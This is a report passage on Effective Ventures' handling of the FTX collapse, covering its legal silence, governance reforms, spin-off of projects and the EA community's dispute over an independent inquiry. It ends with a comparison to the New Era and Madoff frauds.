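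EV's lawyers had repeatedly warned that public statements could be used against it. The shared structure made the risk harder to accept, because a careless remark about FTX by someone at CEA might harm every other project, including those that had no wish to discuss FTX. EV also did not know the facts at first. Even working out how much FTX money it held took time, since the money was spread across two charities and had come from several FTX entities. British and American rules on privilege also differ, so a message that was safe to share with staff in one country might not have been safe in the other.

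Robinson thinks the policy "seriously worsened" the community's understanding of what had happened and reduced its trust in prominent people in EA. When EV pressed its outside lawyers, it often found that their advice was broader than it needed to be. But he remains very unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have protected people from undeserved lawsuits, and the managers who had to decide had little legal experience.

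MacAskill tried several times to publish something about FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised EV not to let him, so his silence in 2023 is poor evidence that he had something to hide. It still did damage, because TIME's account was public for about a year before he published his own. EV's policy doesn't explain why Beckstead has given no public account, since he left EV's board while the Commission's inquiry was still running. His own lawyers may have given him the same advice.

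### New people and new rules

EV appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive of EV UK in November 2022, and Robinson took the same post at EV US two months later. Both boards have since changed completely. Trustees left for different reasons. Some had to stay out of all FTX business and could contribute little, some were burnt out, and at least one disagreed with the board and with EA's leaders. Another left after EV learned of a past safeguarding incident unrelated to FTX. Serving as a trustee had also become much harder, with hour-long meetings twice a week for many months.

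When choosing the replacements, EV put more weight on experience of running organisations and explicitly on integrity, whereas it had previously tended to look for a background in philosophy and familiarity with EA. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest and anything in their past that might cause controversy. EV then contacted former colleagues whom the candidates had not listed as referees. CEA could have learned a lot about Bankman-Fried by doing the same in 2018, when half of his staff had just resigned.

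The main changes to EV's rules appear below, with a judgement of how much each would have helped before November 2022.

| Reform | Earlier weakness | Likely effect in the FTX case |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, and larger legal and finance teams | Volunteer boards made executive decisions | A faster response to the collapse, but little effect on accepting the money |
| Minimum reserves, and limits on when projects may spend | Projects had spent FTX grants before receiving them | Smaller losses, whatever had caused the donor to fail |
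| Trustees declare conflicts at every vote | No routine disclosure | Beckstead and MacAskill would probably have stepped out of decisions about FTX, leaving others to ask the questions |
| Background checks on donors above $50,000 | A policy existed, but it is unclear how much anyone used it | Would not have found the fraud, but might have brought up the complaints of 2018 |
| Clearer and partly anonymous whistleblowing | Staff may not have known about the policy | Little, since Alameda's staff did not work for EV |

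The donor checks are the reform aimed most directly at a future Bankman-Fried. EV now checks anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to it or one of its projects. It keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and at least one project has decided against approaching a donor as a result. Robinson still thinks the checks are unlikely to have uncovered the fraud at FTX, and believes EV would have needed at least an expert audit to find it. The commercial database EV uses draws mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct, and when the Future Fund opened, Bankman-Fried had no criminal record and much admiring press coverage.

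EV has also become more willing to turn down a donor because of his character, even without evidence of a crime. This could have mattered more than the database. If a check had required someone to ask Bankman-Fried's former colleagues about him, write down their answers and show them to trustees without ties to FTX, the whole board would have seen the complaints of 2018. The trustees might still have accepted the money, since by 2022 the critics' predictions about Alameda looked wrong. But they could have taken less of it or kept more in reserve.

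Robinson argues more broadly that EA organisations undervalue experience compared with intelligence and shared values, particularly in law and accounting. One person who knew EV's problems had wanted it to hire more outside experts and made a spreadsheet of its major problems to support the case, but found that the experts had done worse than EA insiders about as often as they had done better. Another person who tried something similar got similar results. A sceptical reader pointed out that experts who arrive in the middle of a crisis inherit other people's decisions, so the tally may be poor evidence of whether hiring them earlier would have prevented it. That objection seems strong for accounting, where the standard practice of waiting for a grant to arrive before spending it would have spared EV part of its financial crisis.

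### An unfinished break-up

In November 2023 the trustees of EV UK decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and then wind the charity down. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and separation would stop one project's lawsuit or scandal from hurting the others. EV expected the process to take one to two years.

The departures from Effective Ventures have taken longer. BlueDot, Longview and the magazine Asterisk were among the earlier ones to leave. For the later departures, Giving What We Can gave the date of its own exit and Effective Ventures gave the dates of the next four.

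| Project | Left EV |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |
| CEA, including EA Funds | Still inside in early 2026 |

EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) planned to leave EV together as one organisation on 1 July 2025, according to their *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (April 2025). They merged on that date but stayed inside EV. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) confirmed that CEA was the last project still in EV and gave a new target of early to mid-2026 for leaving. There seems to be no public confirmation that CEA has left. EV UK was still on the charity register in late July 2026, and its entry, the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation*, still named 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can as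 current projects.

Winding down has been expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to EV UK towards the cost of CEA's departure, and Open Philanthropy gave a further $990,000 to EV US. EV UK first tried to sell Wytham Abbey for what it had paid, then cut the price and recorded a loss of £8.6 million, more than twice what it returned to the FTX estate. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m amid closure plans* (2026) gives the final price as £5.95 million. The money for the house had come from Open Philanthropy, not from crypto as the headline might suggest.

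The new bodies are legally separate, but many of the same people run them. When it became independent, 80,000 Hours announced boards that included a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy who had once worked for 80,000 Hours, the chief operating officers of CEA and Longview, and EV's own general counsel, who was about to move to CEA. This overlap may be hard to avoid, because few people both understand the work and are willing to serve without pay. Separating the charities stops a creditor of one from taking another's money, but it does much less to bring in outsiders who would question a donor everyone else trusts.

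Disclosure at EV UK has improved, but it can't fix the problems of a small board. One of the charity's three trustees works for Open Philanthropy and has significant influence over some of its grants to EV's projects. Another used to co-direct Effective Altruism Germany, which received about £425,000 from EV UK in the year to June 2025. The accounts disclose both connections, and the second trustee took no part in decisions about the grants to Effective Altruism Germany. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to declare such ties. But if these two trustees had to step out of the same decision, only one would be left to make it. Robinson thinks the boards of both charities are too small, partly for this reason.

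The same accounts show that the reforms have done little to reduce EV UK's reliance on one donor. Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million of EV UK's £11.2 million in donations and grants that year, or 63%, up from 47% the year before, when EV UK housed more projects. The trustees list this as a risk and say they would expect "ample warning" if Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding a project. That is reasonable if the funder changes its mind, but it may give no warning if it fails financially.

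## Rival post-mortems and the call for a public inquiry

EV reformed itself but never published an account of what went wrong. Members of EA wrote their own accounts, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They disagreed about the cause and therefore about the remedy, and some concluded that only an outside inquiry could settle the disagreement.

### Governance, insularity and trust

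James Fodor (2022), in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, placed the collapse in a pattern of failures at EA organisations going back to the movement's beginning, whereas some forum users described it as a one-off disaster that nobody could have prepared for. Fodor, a long-standing EA member with no inside knowledge of FTX, blamed weak governance norms, such as a lack of transparency. He did not want every local group to write elaborate rules, but he thought that consistently applying ordinary principles of good governance would have made many of the failures much less severe.

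Later evidence about EV mostly supports him, since it had written financial policies and then not followed them. EV may also have failed to follow its policy for checking all donors, which it drew up in 2021 after an embarrassing gift from another crypto billionaire whose offshore exchange ran into legal trouble. Critics commenting on an anonymous forum post, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024), asked whether anyone had applied that policy to FTX, though one doubted that it would have flagged Bankman-Fried.

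Governance failures explain less of what happened in 2018, because a board can follow every procedure and still believe the wrong person. CEA's trustees reportedly discussed the complaints about Alameda, as a well-run board should, but took no action.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had criticised the movement from within, put more weight on how its leaders handled power. In her 2023 Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk*, she argued that EA had become insular and overconfident and should be humbler and less centralised. A commenter on Milan Griffes's forum post linking to the article noted that Cremer did not see longtermism or utilitarianism as the main driver of Bankman-Fried's conduct.

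Cremer had criticised EA before the collapse, saying on a podcast in May 2022 that it had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". But so general a warning would have been just as true if FTX had been honest, so the collapse confirms it less than it seems to. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), by Calum Carmichael, an academic at Carleton University in Canada, quotes a more specific warning from a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Sven Rone. Rone wrote that relying on very rich people such as Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest for EA, and that attacks on him, on FTX or on crypto could tarnish the movement. Rone identified Bankman-Fried as a risk two months before the collapse, but was worried about EA's judgement and reputation and did not suggest theft.

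Leaders can behave as Cremer describes without being dishonest. According to the forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, the leaders of any social movement tend to overvalue measures that increase their own control, sometimes without noticing. On this view, EA's leaders could easily have judged a donor who multiplied their budgets to be good for the world, and would have struggled to tell how much the budgets influenced that judgment.

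In 2024, MacAskill concluded that he had been too ready to assume that people in the movement were honest. One commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX* suspected that the opposite was closer to the truth, claiming that people in EA had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while founding less than 0.1% of start-ups.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. If EA members founded one start-up in a thousand and fraud were equally likely at every start-up, the chance that at least one of the ten largest frauds would be theirs is about 1%. But the world has many groups of that size, and people did this calculation for EA only because the fraud had already happened there. Start-ups in general are also the wrong comparison, because EA had steered its members towards finance, where very large frauds are more common. A comparison with other young crypto billionaires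 would probably make EA look much less unusual. The figures therefore give little reason to think EA members are less honest than other people, and no reason to think they are more honest, as MacAskill regretted assuming.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, published his reflections in March 2023. He called FTX "the worst setback the community has ever faced" and hoped that EA would use its second decade to fix its problems. A reader complained that he had not mentioned the warnings of 2018, although some people at 80,000 Hours had been in the group that left Alameda and thought badly of Bankman-Fried. The anonymous poster adds that the charity's public list of its mistakes omits both the warnings and the fact that Bankman-Fried was one of its four largest donors before he founded Alameda. Accepting that money was reasonable, as the poster says. But people inside 80,000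 Hours knew about the 2018 split and the charity still held him up as a model, so its own account would be among the most useful.

### One man's crime

Other members thought the soul-searching was a mistake. One commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX*, who had spent 20 years at a multinational company, argued that Bankman-Fried, not EA, had committed the crimes. The commenter thought EA should say that it was one of his victims and avoid admitting errors that the public would mistake for guilt. A commenter under the anonymous post repeated the common point that the market had missed the fraud too, and suggested that anyone with clear warnings could have made money by investing in FTX's competitors.

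But few of the people asking for an inquiry say that EA's leaders should have discovered the theft. The anonymous author calls it incredibly unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it. The author criticizes how leaders treated the reports of dishonesty and what they have said since the collapse.

It is also inaccurate to blame Sam Bankman-Fried alone, since three of his deputies pleaded guilty. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* (2024), an anonymous review drafted in November 2022, argues that FTX's bankruptcy, risky bets and bad management distracted people from the main problem, which was financial crime. If FTX had failed through honest but reckless trading, the lesson for EA would be to keep larger reserves. But several people who shared EA's aims committed a crime, which raises the question of whether anything in those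 aims made it easier.

The most common explanation is Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. Suppose a donor can stake $100 million on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The average outcome is $102 million. A donor who thinks each extra dollar does as much good as the last should take the bet, and keep taking it with the winnings. After ten such bets the average outcome is about $122 million, but the chance of having any money left is only about one in 840. Most donors would refuse the bet because they think the second $100 million does less good than the first. A forum commenter recalled Bankman-Fried saying that he thought each extra dollar did as much good as the last, and noted that most people in EA do not think so.

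This might explain why Bankman-Fried gambled, but it does not explain the theft. Gambling with one's own fortune is legal, and someone who does it still has to decide to use other people's deposits. He denies stealing, and there is no public evidence that his deputies justified moving the deposits by the good they hoped to do. Ideas he took from EA may have contributed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that EA gave him staff, early capital and a good reputation.

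### The 2023 reforms project

The nearest thing to a collective response was a project led by Julia Wise of CEA's community health team, with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. According to *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023), Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members, current and former leaders of EA organisations and experts on whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly every forum post and comment on reform from the previous year, and about a dozen other people commented on drafts and ideas.

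Wise and her colleagues advised two large organisations on who should sit on their boards, and published guidance on whistleblowing and on conflicts of interest among grantmakers. They also collected advice from people who had worked at organisations whose leaders had gone badly wrong. It is unclear how much of this anyone adopted. Both organisations were already reviewing their boards, and Wise and her colleagues do not say whether either followed the advice.

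They found few reforms that everyone liked. Thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a proposal was promising or harmful, and Gooen tended to prefer central solutions while Wise leaned towards leaving things to each organisation. Having a wider range of funders seemed more clearly good, but they thought it would be hard to achieve.

The whole project took about two months of one person's working time. They had first called it a taskforce, which they came to regard as a mistake because the name made it sound more official and comprehensive than it was. Four larger jobs remained for someone else:

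- more capacity to investigate people or organisations that seem suspect
- managing risk across EA as a whole, instead of separately in each organisation
- better legal and staffing advice for EA organisations
- a comprehensive investigation of the links between EA and FTX

Two of the three worked for organisations whose leaders had reportedly heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried, so they were poorly placed to do the fourth job. Gooen wrote in the comments that no EA organisation had seen it as its job to examine FTX, since Open Philanthropy was in a sense a competitor and CEA was taking FTX's money. He added that Open Philanthropy would probably have to fund or organise any inquiry, which might make the inquiry less likely to reveal Open Philanthropy's own mistakes.

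### Kagan's resignation and the missing post-mortem

The argument became public in April 2024, when Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee of EV's American charity, published *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024). She wrote that she had resigned the year before because of significant disagreements with the board and with EA's leaders about their conduct before and after the collapse. She believed that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, tied the movement to FTX and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations.

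Kagan supported EV's decisions to repay the FTX estate and to break itself up. She asked for an external investigation with public findings, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for. She thought EV's own investigation was far from enough, because it dealt mainly with EV's legal exposure and most of its results stayed private. She had not spoken earlier because it would have been very hard on her and she had not expected it to make a difference.

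Kagan did not name the leaders she meant or describe particular incidents, so nobody could reply in detail, and one reader found the vagueness frustrating. Her position still gives her account some weight. In January 2023 the board of EV US had three members, according to a commenter, and Beckstead was staying out of FTX matters, which left Kagan as one of only two trustees dealing with the aftermath there. Her statement received 357 points from forum users, more than the later anonymous post (141) or EV's eventual reply to the critics (191). That suggests wide sympathy for her among forum users, who may not be typical of the movement.

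Rob Bensinger, a long-standing member of the community, asked in a comment on her statement why EA had not paid even one investigator to establish the facts, when it had happily spent hundreds of hours on contests for criticism of itself. He did not want EA to accept more blame than it deserved, and thought it unsurprising that its members had missed the fraud. But he wanted to know what had happened to the warnings, so that people could handle future ones better.

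Two days later Bensinger reported a conversation with someone who had been involved in EA's response to the collapse. This person blamed practical obstacles: everyone was exhausted, lawyers were telling people not to talk, old promises of confidentiality covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might force an investigator to hand over what witnesses had said. The person also thought that many leaders found the subject dull because they believed they already knew what had happened.

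Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, doubted that reputation had little to do with it. He thought leaders would have welcomed a perfect inquiry but feared the embarrassment of an imperfect one, and so demanded a standard that nobody could meet. Gooen's guess was that an inquiry would mean a few people at the top investigating one another for the benefit of a community that had little power over them.

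In July 2024 the anonymous post gathered the public evidence for an inquiry. Its strongest example is the July 2022 Slack message that warned leaders about Bankman-Fried's reputation. The post cites a report in The New Yorker that the message also said someone in government was investigating him for a crime. A participant told the magazine that there had been "surprisingly little engagement", and MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the warnings it described. The author noted that, 20 months after the bankruptcy, no leader had publicly said anything beyond not having personally seen the message.

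The message was second-hand, and its readers could not have checked whether the investigation existed. But the Future Fund was still making grants that month, and an organisation that took the message seriously could have slowed its spending without accusing anyone. It is not known whether anyone considered this, and several of the rival diagnoses also depend on unknown facts.

| Diagnosis | A question that bears on it | Who could answer |
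|---|---|---|
| Weak governance | Did anyone apply the 2021 donor policy to FTX? | EV |
| Insularity | Who read the Slack warning, and did anyone act on it? | Members of the channel |
| Misplaced trust | What did CEA's reported 2019 investigation of Alameda find? | CEA |
| Attitudes to risk | Did people at FTX use EA ideas to justify moving deposits? | Ellison, Wang and Singh |
| One man's crime | Did people in EA outside FTX know how entangled it was with Alameda? | Its former staff, investors and advisers |

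### Whether rumours could have caught him

Ben West, who had until recently run CEA on an interim basis, expected an inquiry to be boring for a different reason. In his comments under Kagan's statement, he argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud. He said a bank would be badly run if its main defence was to "hope the executives hear rumors of malfeasance", and that after a fraud nobody would advise it to listen to rumours more carefully. He thought crime was common enough among large donors that 80,000 Hours should expect some risk from anyone it featured. He also cited *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime, which claims that character traits do not predict such crimes well.

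David Mathers, another forum user, replied that "rumour" was a misleading word for what leaders had reportedly heard, because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had described specific, serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Mathers also wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but supported him publicly because of the possible benefits. Bensinger agreed about the word and added that anyone might turn out to be dishonest, so a leader's decision should depend on how strong the evidence was.

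West and Mathers were answering different questions. As West said, former colleagues' reports are weak evidence that an exchange is stealing deposits, but they are the kind of evidence people normally use to decide whether to vouch for its founder. An employer who hears from three of an applicant's former colleagues that he misled each of them would not dismiss this as gossip, and she could turn him down without proof of a crime.

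Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from West's argument. He thought EA still relied on rumours as its main defence against dishonest people, and that studying in detail how this had failed was the best way to persuade leaders to replace it. West asked why they should not look for a replacement directly. He suggested a voluntary pledge under which companies founded to fund charity would adopt some of the controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that imposes strict accounting rules on listed companies. He admitted that such controls are costly enough to keep many firms from listing. Another commenter thought much lighter checks would do, because a competent forensic accountant at FTX would have noticed the mixed bank accounts within days.

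West's approach seems better for preventing theft, and an inquiry would add little, since accountants already know how to find commingled funds. But they cannot explain why a charity ignored its former staff. EA also has to decide who could require a donor to accept such checks, and West conceded that standard methods assume a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody in EA has.

### The case against an inquiry

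Robinson gave the fullest case against an inquiry in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, published in October 2024, when he was running both CEA and EV US. He thought some people wanted an inquiry to rebuild trust by finding out who knew what and when, while others wanted a "blameless post-mortem" of the kind used in aviation, which looks for faults in a system without punishing the people who made errors. He doubted that an inquiry would achieve either purpose.

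He expected an inquiry to find little new after a criminal trial and the work of many journalists, and he had met supporters of an inquiry who did not know what was already public. He thought anything new would have to come from people with legal or reputational reasons to keep quiet. They would talk only in confidence, so the published findings would be too vague to convince anyone who doubted them. He expected sceptics to distrust an investigator from inside EA and members to distrust one from outside. He also thought an inquiry would cost too much money and take too much staff time.

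Cost is probably his weakest reason. EV repaid $26.8 million to the FTX estate. An inquiry as expensive as Mintz's, at roughly $750,000, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another loss that size by about three percentage points. A new inquiry might also cost less than Mintz's, because Mintz was partly preparing for a possible lawsuit. One forum commenter estimated that a thorough inquiry would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's work. Even a cheap inquiry would be a waste of money if nobody acted on the findings.

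Confidentiality is a more serious problem, though it affects some questions more than others. People who confided in Wise or MacAskill may refuse to have their words published, but EV could find out from its own files whether anyone had applied the 2021 donor policy to FTX, and could publish the answer without naming anyone.

On who could credibly investigate, Robinson argued that outsiders struggle to understand the community, and that "our standards for evidence and reasoning are unusually high". This is close to the belief that Cremer and MacAskill blamed for part of the failure, that people inside the movement judge better than people outside it, though he may be right that a law firm or a journalist would misread some of EA's customs. Habryka suggested someone known to be independent whom members would still respect, such as the economist Tyler Cowen or someone from the research group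 Rethink Priorities. For this to work, CEA and EV would have to share information and let their staff speak freely.

Critics also proposed a way to make findings credible while protecting witnesses. The proposal came up under a forum post by Emma, of CEA's communications team, where people were arguing about Robinson's opinion article in the Washington Post. Robinson had cited the Mintz investigation as part of EA's "reflection and institutional reform". Habryka replied that the investigation had obstructed reflection, among other things by stopping MacAskill from publishing. Someone who was on one of EV's boards at the time found the article slightly disingenuous but defended the investigation. They argued that it would have been riskier for an organisation with something to hide, because anyone who had read a damning report could have leaked it.

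Another commenter answered that perhaps 10 to 15 people had seen the full report, almost all of them insiders or lawyers who would lose their licences if they leaked it. EV could instead have published a list of specific questions before the investigation began, with a fixed scale of possible answers from "ruled out with very high confidence" to "almost certain". Readers would have drawn their own conclusions from any answer it withheld, so EV would have had a strong reason to publish them all. The former board member admitted they had not thought of this. The method would not have required naming any witnesses, and it would still work now for any question that somebody has records to answer.

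### Legal caution and reluctance

By March 2023, MacAskill felt ready to publish a blog post about FTX. According to his *Personal reflections on FTX*, Mintz's lawyers thought his statements might influence what other witnesses told them, and he recalls that they came close to saying they would resign if he published. EV followed the lawyers' view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he could not judge the risk himself.

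A commenter also warned that someone who sued a charity and got past the first stage could force it to hand over internal messages and could question its leaders under oath. This would embarrass most organisations that had just made a serious error, even if they had done nothing illegal. In April 2024 a CEA employee told Bensinger that staff also worried about the Charity Commission, which might misread a frank sentence written for other members of EA as an admission of something worse.

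But these reasons expired one after another.

| Reason for caution | When it ended or eased |
|---|---|
| EV had to approve any statement about FTX | Eased in February 2023 |
| The Mintz investigation | September 2023 |
| The FTX estate's claim against EV | Settled by December 2023 |
| Bankman-Fried's trial and sentencing | March 2024 |
| The Charity Commission's inquiry into EV UK | May 2024 |

Five months after the last of these, Robinson set out his objections, which by then were mostly about cost, novelty and credibility. Some legal risk remained, particularly for individuals, since anyone can still file a lawsuit. But legal caution explains the silence of 2023 much better than it explains the decision of late 2024.

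The best explanation for the later period is probably what the insider told Bensinger, that leaders thought they already knew what had happened. There is no evidence that they were hiding something worse. But what they knew came largely from conversations with colleagues and friends, which was also how the complaints about Bankman-Fried had spread in 2018. People who rely on such conversations hear mostly from those they already trust, and they have little reason to pay a stranger to check. This counts as reluctance to scrutinise insiders, although most of the people involved probably wouldn't describe it that way.

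It was also unclear who was responsible for holding an inquiry, as both Kagan and Robinson say. CEA and Open Philanthropy could each reasonably think that an inquiry into the whole movement was beyond its remit. That does not excuse an organisation from answering questions about its own past. TIME and Semafor reported in 2022 and 2023 that CEA had examined the allegations against Bankman-Fried, but in July 2024 the anonymous author could find no leader who had acknowledged the examination. A promise of confidentiality might explain why CEA would not describe what it found, but it hardly explains why CEA would not say whether the examination took place.

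No organisation seems to have opened a general inquiry since, although a July 2025 forum post on structural flaws in EA still linked to Kagan's statement. EV, which commissioned the Mintz investigation and employed many of the people investigators would want to interview, is closing down, so any later inquiry will depend on whoever keeps its records.

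## Two earlier frauds that spread through trusted networks: New Era and Madoff

Other close-knit communities had trusted the wrong person with money before effective altruism did. In an affinity fraud, the fraudster belongs or pretends to belong to a religious, ethnic or professional group, and uses its members' trust in one another to find victims. He often wins over respected members first, who then vouch for a scheme they believe in. According to the SEC's *Affinity Fraud*, these leaders often turn out to be victims too. Two American cases, one mostly among evangelical Christians and the other partly in Jewish philanthropy, help show how unusual EA's failure was.

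Both were Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. FTX also had a real business that earned fees, so the comparison is mainly about how people came to trust the man in charge.

### New Era's matching gifts

John G. Bennett, a Philadelphia businessman and active churchgoer, started the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy in 1989. He asked donors to leave a gift with New Era for a few months. He said a wealthy anonymous donor would then match it, and New Era would send the doubled sum to a charity they chose. Later he let charities deposit their own money on the same terms. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Bennett* (1998), the anonymous donor did not exist. Bennett used new deposits to double the old ones, and he moved some of the money into his own struggling businesses.

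A scheme that doubles every deposit has to grow very fast. If it takes in $1 million and owes $2 million nine months later, it needs $2 million in new deposits to pay it, then $4 million to cover those, and so on. After eight doublings, or six years, it needs $256 million every nine months. Smith (2020), in *25 Years Ago*, describes how Bennett kept going by stretching the wait for payment from three months to ten and paying recruiters 10% of what they raised.

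The fraud spread from Bennett's friends to the institutions they belonged to. More than 180 evangelical schools and organisations lost money, according to the indictment, and so did secular bodies in Philadelphia. The Academy of Natural Sciences had deposited $2.7 million, a tenth of its endowment, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *U. had millions in bankrupt charity's fund* (1995).

New Era took in about $354 million over six years, and its victims were about $135 million short when it failed. Its bankruptcy filing in May 1995 listed $551 million in liabilities against $80 million in assets, but the liabilities included matching money that had never existed. The youth ministry Young Life appeared as a creditor for $11 million although it had deposited only $2.5 million of its own money, according to Christianity Today's *Ministry Funds Lost in New Era Bankruptcy*.

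Accounts differ on how much the victims got back. Smith writes that about $135 million was never returned, but the sentencing report quoted by the appeals court gives that figure as the loss when the fraud came to light. The Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability (ECFA), which accredits evangelical charities, claims that 90% of the money was returned. Albert Meyer, the accountant who had tried to expose the scheme, told Smith that the true share was much lower.

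Bennett pleaded no contest to all 82 charges but did not admit intending any crime, and his lawyer told the court that religious fervour had driven him. He received 12 years in prison, and the Third Circuit upheld the sentence.

### How Spring Arbor College received Albert Meyer

Meyer taught accounting at Spring Arbor, a small Christian college in Michigan, and also checked its bank statements for about $9 an hour. One statement showed a transfer of $296,000 to the Heritage of Value Foundation, which Meyer could not find in a directory of foundations. He called the directory's editor and learned that the name belonged to New Era.

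His boss explained the matching scheme and said that New Era invested the deposits in government bonds and lived off the interest. Meyer worked out that $296,000 at 5% would earn less than $4,000 in 90 days, which could not pay for an organisation of New Era's size. He also asked why the college had to hand over its money, since an escrow account held by an independent third party would have shown good faith just as well.

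Smith, who relied largely on interviews with Meyer, writes that the college's controller did not dispute Meyer's concerns but said the board had approved the payment. The board's chairman was not convinced by Meyer but was worried enough to propose a visit to Bennett. When New Era repaid the college's first deposit with a matching gift, a colleague waved the cheque in Meyer's face. The college president told Meyer to keep quiet. Meyer told Christianity Today that officials at Spring Arbor and other Christian organisations had accused him of "biting the hand that feeds us".

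A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors on time until it collapses, so the cheque was what Meyer's theory predicted. It still seemed to settle the argument, much as Alameda's profits later seemed to refute the people who had left the firm.

Meyer wrote to the SEC, the tax authorities, the accountants' professional body and a Philadelphia newspaper, and says they all dismissed his concerns. He also went to the ECFA. According to The NonProfit Times, he obtained New Era's tax filings after several attempts, and they convinced him that he was right. New Era's 1993 return showed $33,788 in interest and earnings on $41.3 million of contributions. Even at 3% a year for three months, the contributions should have earned about $310,000. Meyer passed what he knew to Steve Stecklow of the Wall Street Journal, whose first article appeared on 15 May 1995, the day New Era filed for bankruptcy. The college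 president later rang him to admit that Meyer had been right.

Bennett lied to the people who did ask questions. He told potential donors that prominent people sat on New Era's board and that their deposits were in escrow or a similar arrangement. He gave the tax authorities invented board minutes and received a favourable audit letter. When some charities wanted proof that their money was safe, he told them they could ring Prudential Securities, which would confirm that it held a treasury bill in their name. The bills were real, but Bennett had pledged them as security for a loan that eventually reached $50 million. A bank's confirmation therefore proves little unless it also covers whether anyone else has a claim on the assets.

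Biola University in California avoided losing money to New Era without proving that Bennett was lying. Its finance staff and auditors doubted that New Era could produce acceptable audited accounts, so the university put its money in escrow instead of paying him, according to Christianity Today's *The ‘Post-New Era’ Era*. The Coalition for Christian Colleges and Universities deposited $350,000 with New Era even though its own lawyers and auditors would not vouch for the scheme.

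### Madoff and the two investment committees

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York financier, was arrested in December 2008 after telling his family that his investment business was a giant Ponzi scheme. He had reported steady gains of 10% or more a year, whatever the markets did. His clients included charities, celebrities, banks and hedge funds.

Mitchell Zuckoff, who wrote a history of Charles Ponzi's fraud, argued in Fortune's *Charities* (2008) that foundations suited Madoff unusually well. Ponzi schemes usually fail when too many investors withdraw at once. American law requires a foundation to spend about 5% of its assets a year, and most spend little more, so Madoff could expect small and predictable withdrawals. Foundations wanted a safe return that covered the 5%. Zuckoff calculated that Madoff could pay 5% a year on $1 billion for 20 years without investing any of it.

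That is somewhat too long, because the foundations would have withdrawn 5% of the rising value on their statements. If Madoff reported gains of 12% a year and they took out 5%, the stated value would grow by 7% a year and the real money would run out in the thirteenth year. Still, New Era owed its depositors double their money within months. Zuckoff's theory is a guess about Madoff's motives, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* points out that only a fraction of his money came from foundations and charities.

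NCRP, a group that monitors American philanthropy, counted 105 foundations that lost between 30% and 100% of their assets to Madoff's fraud in its report *The Ethics Conundrum for Foundations* (2014). Their median board had three members, and only 15% had five or more. This fits the idea that small boards ask too few questions, but NCRP looked only at foundations that had invested with Madoff. Without the same figures for foundations that hadn't, we can't tell whether those with small boards were more likely to invest with him.

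Many charities reached Madoff through J. Ezra Merkin, a well-known investor and philanthropist whose fund, Ascot Partners, placed almost all its money with Madoff. The New York attorney general alleged that 35 non-profit organisations had $215 million in Ascot by the end of 2008, and that most of Ascot's investors did not know Madoff held the money (*People v Merkin*, New York Supreme Court, 2010). Merkin charged an annual fee of 1% of the money invested, rising to 1.5% from 2003.

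He was also a trustee of Yeshiva University in New York and chaired its investment committee while Madoff was the university's treasurer, according to The Forward's *Merkin Seen as Enabler for Madoff*. The university had a large stake in Ascot. If it paid the standard fee on $100 million, Merkin would have earned $1.5 million a year from an investment his committee was supposed to judge.

People close to Yeshiva University told the Jewish news agency JTA that about $100 million had ended up with Madoff without the board's knowledge. That was probably the value on paper. The blogger Soltan (2009) quoted a press report that Yeshiva had invested $14.5 million, which Madoff's invented gains had turned into $110 million. Much of the money the university had been counting on, and thought it had lost, may never have existed.

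Some trustees had objected to the arrangement before 2008. They knew of nothing wrong with Merkin or Madoff, but they thought conflicts of interest were bad practice whoever was involved. Longer-serving trustees insisted that Merkin was respected and trustworthy. The university had spent more than a year discussing stricter rules and planned to introduce them in 2009.

Merkin also chaired the investment committee of UJA-Federation of New York, a large Jewish charity. The federation had no money in Ascot or with Madoff, partly because it barred committee members from directing its funds, according to JTA. One insider told JTA that some board members had complained about missing a good investment. The contrast is striking because the same man chaired both committees. The rule worked without requiring the federation's board to suspect him of anything.

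Nobody accused Merkin of knowing about the fraud. He said he had lost heavily himself, and his lawyer called the attorney general's lawsuit "hasty and ill-conceived", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York charges Madoff ‘feeder’ Ezra Merkin with fraud* (2009). The judge refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage had to assume the allegations were true. In 2012 Merkin agreed to pay $410 million, and the attorney general dropped the charges (CNNMoney, 2012).

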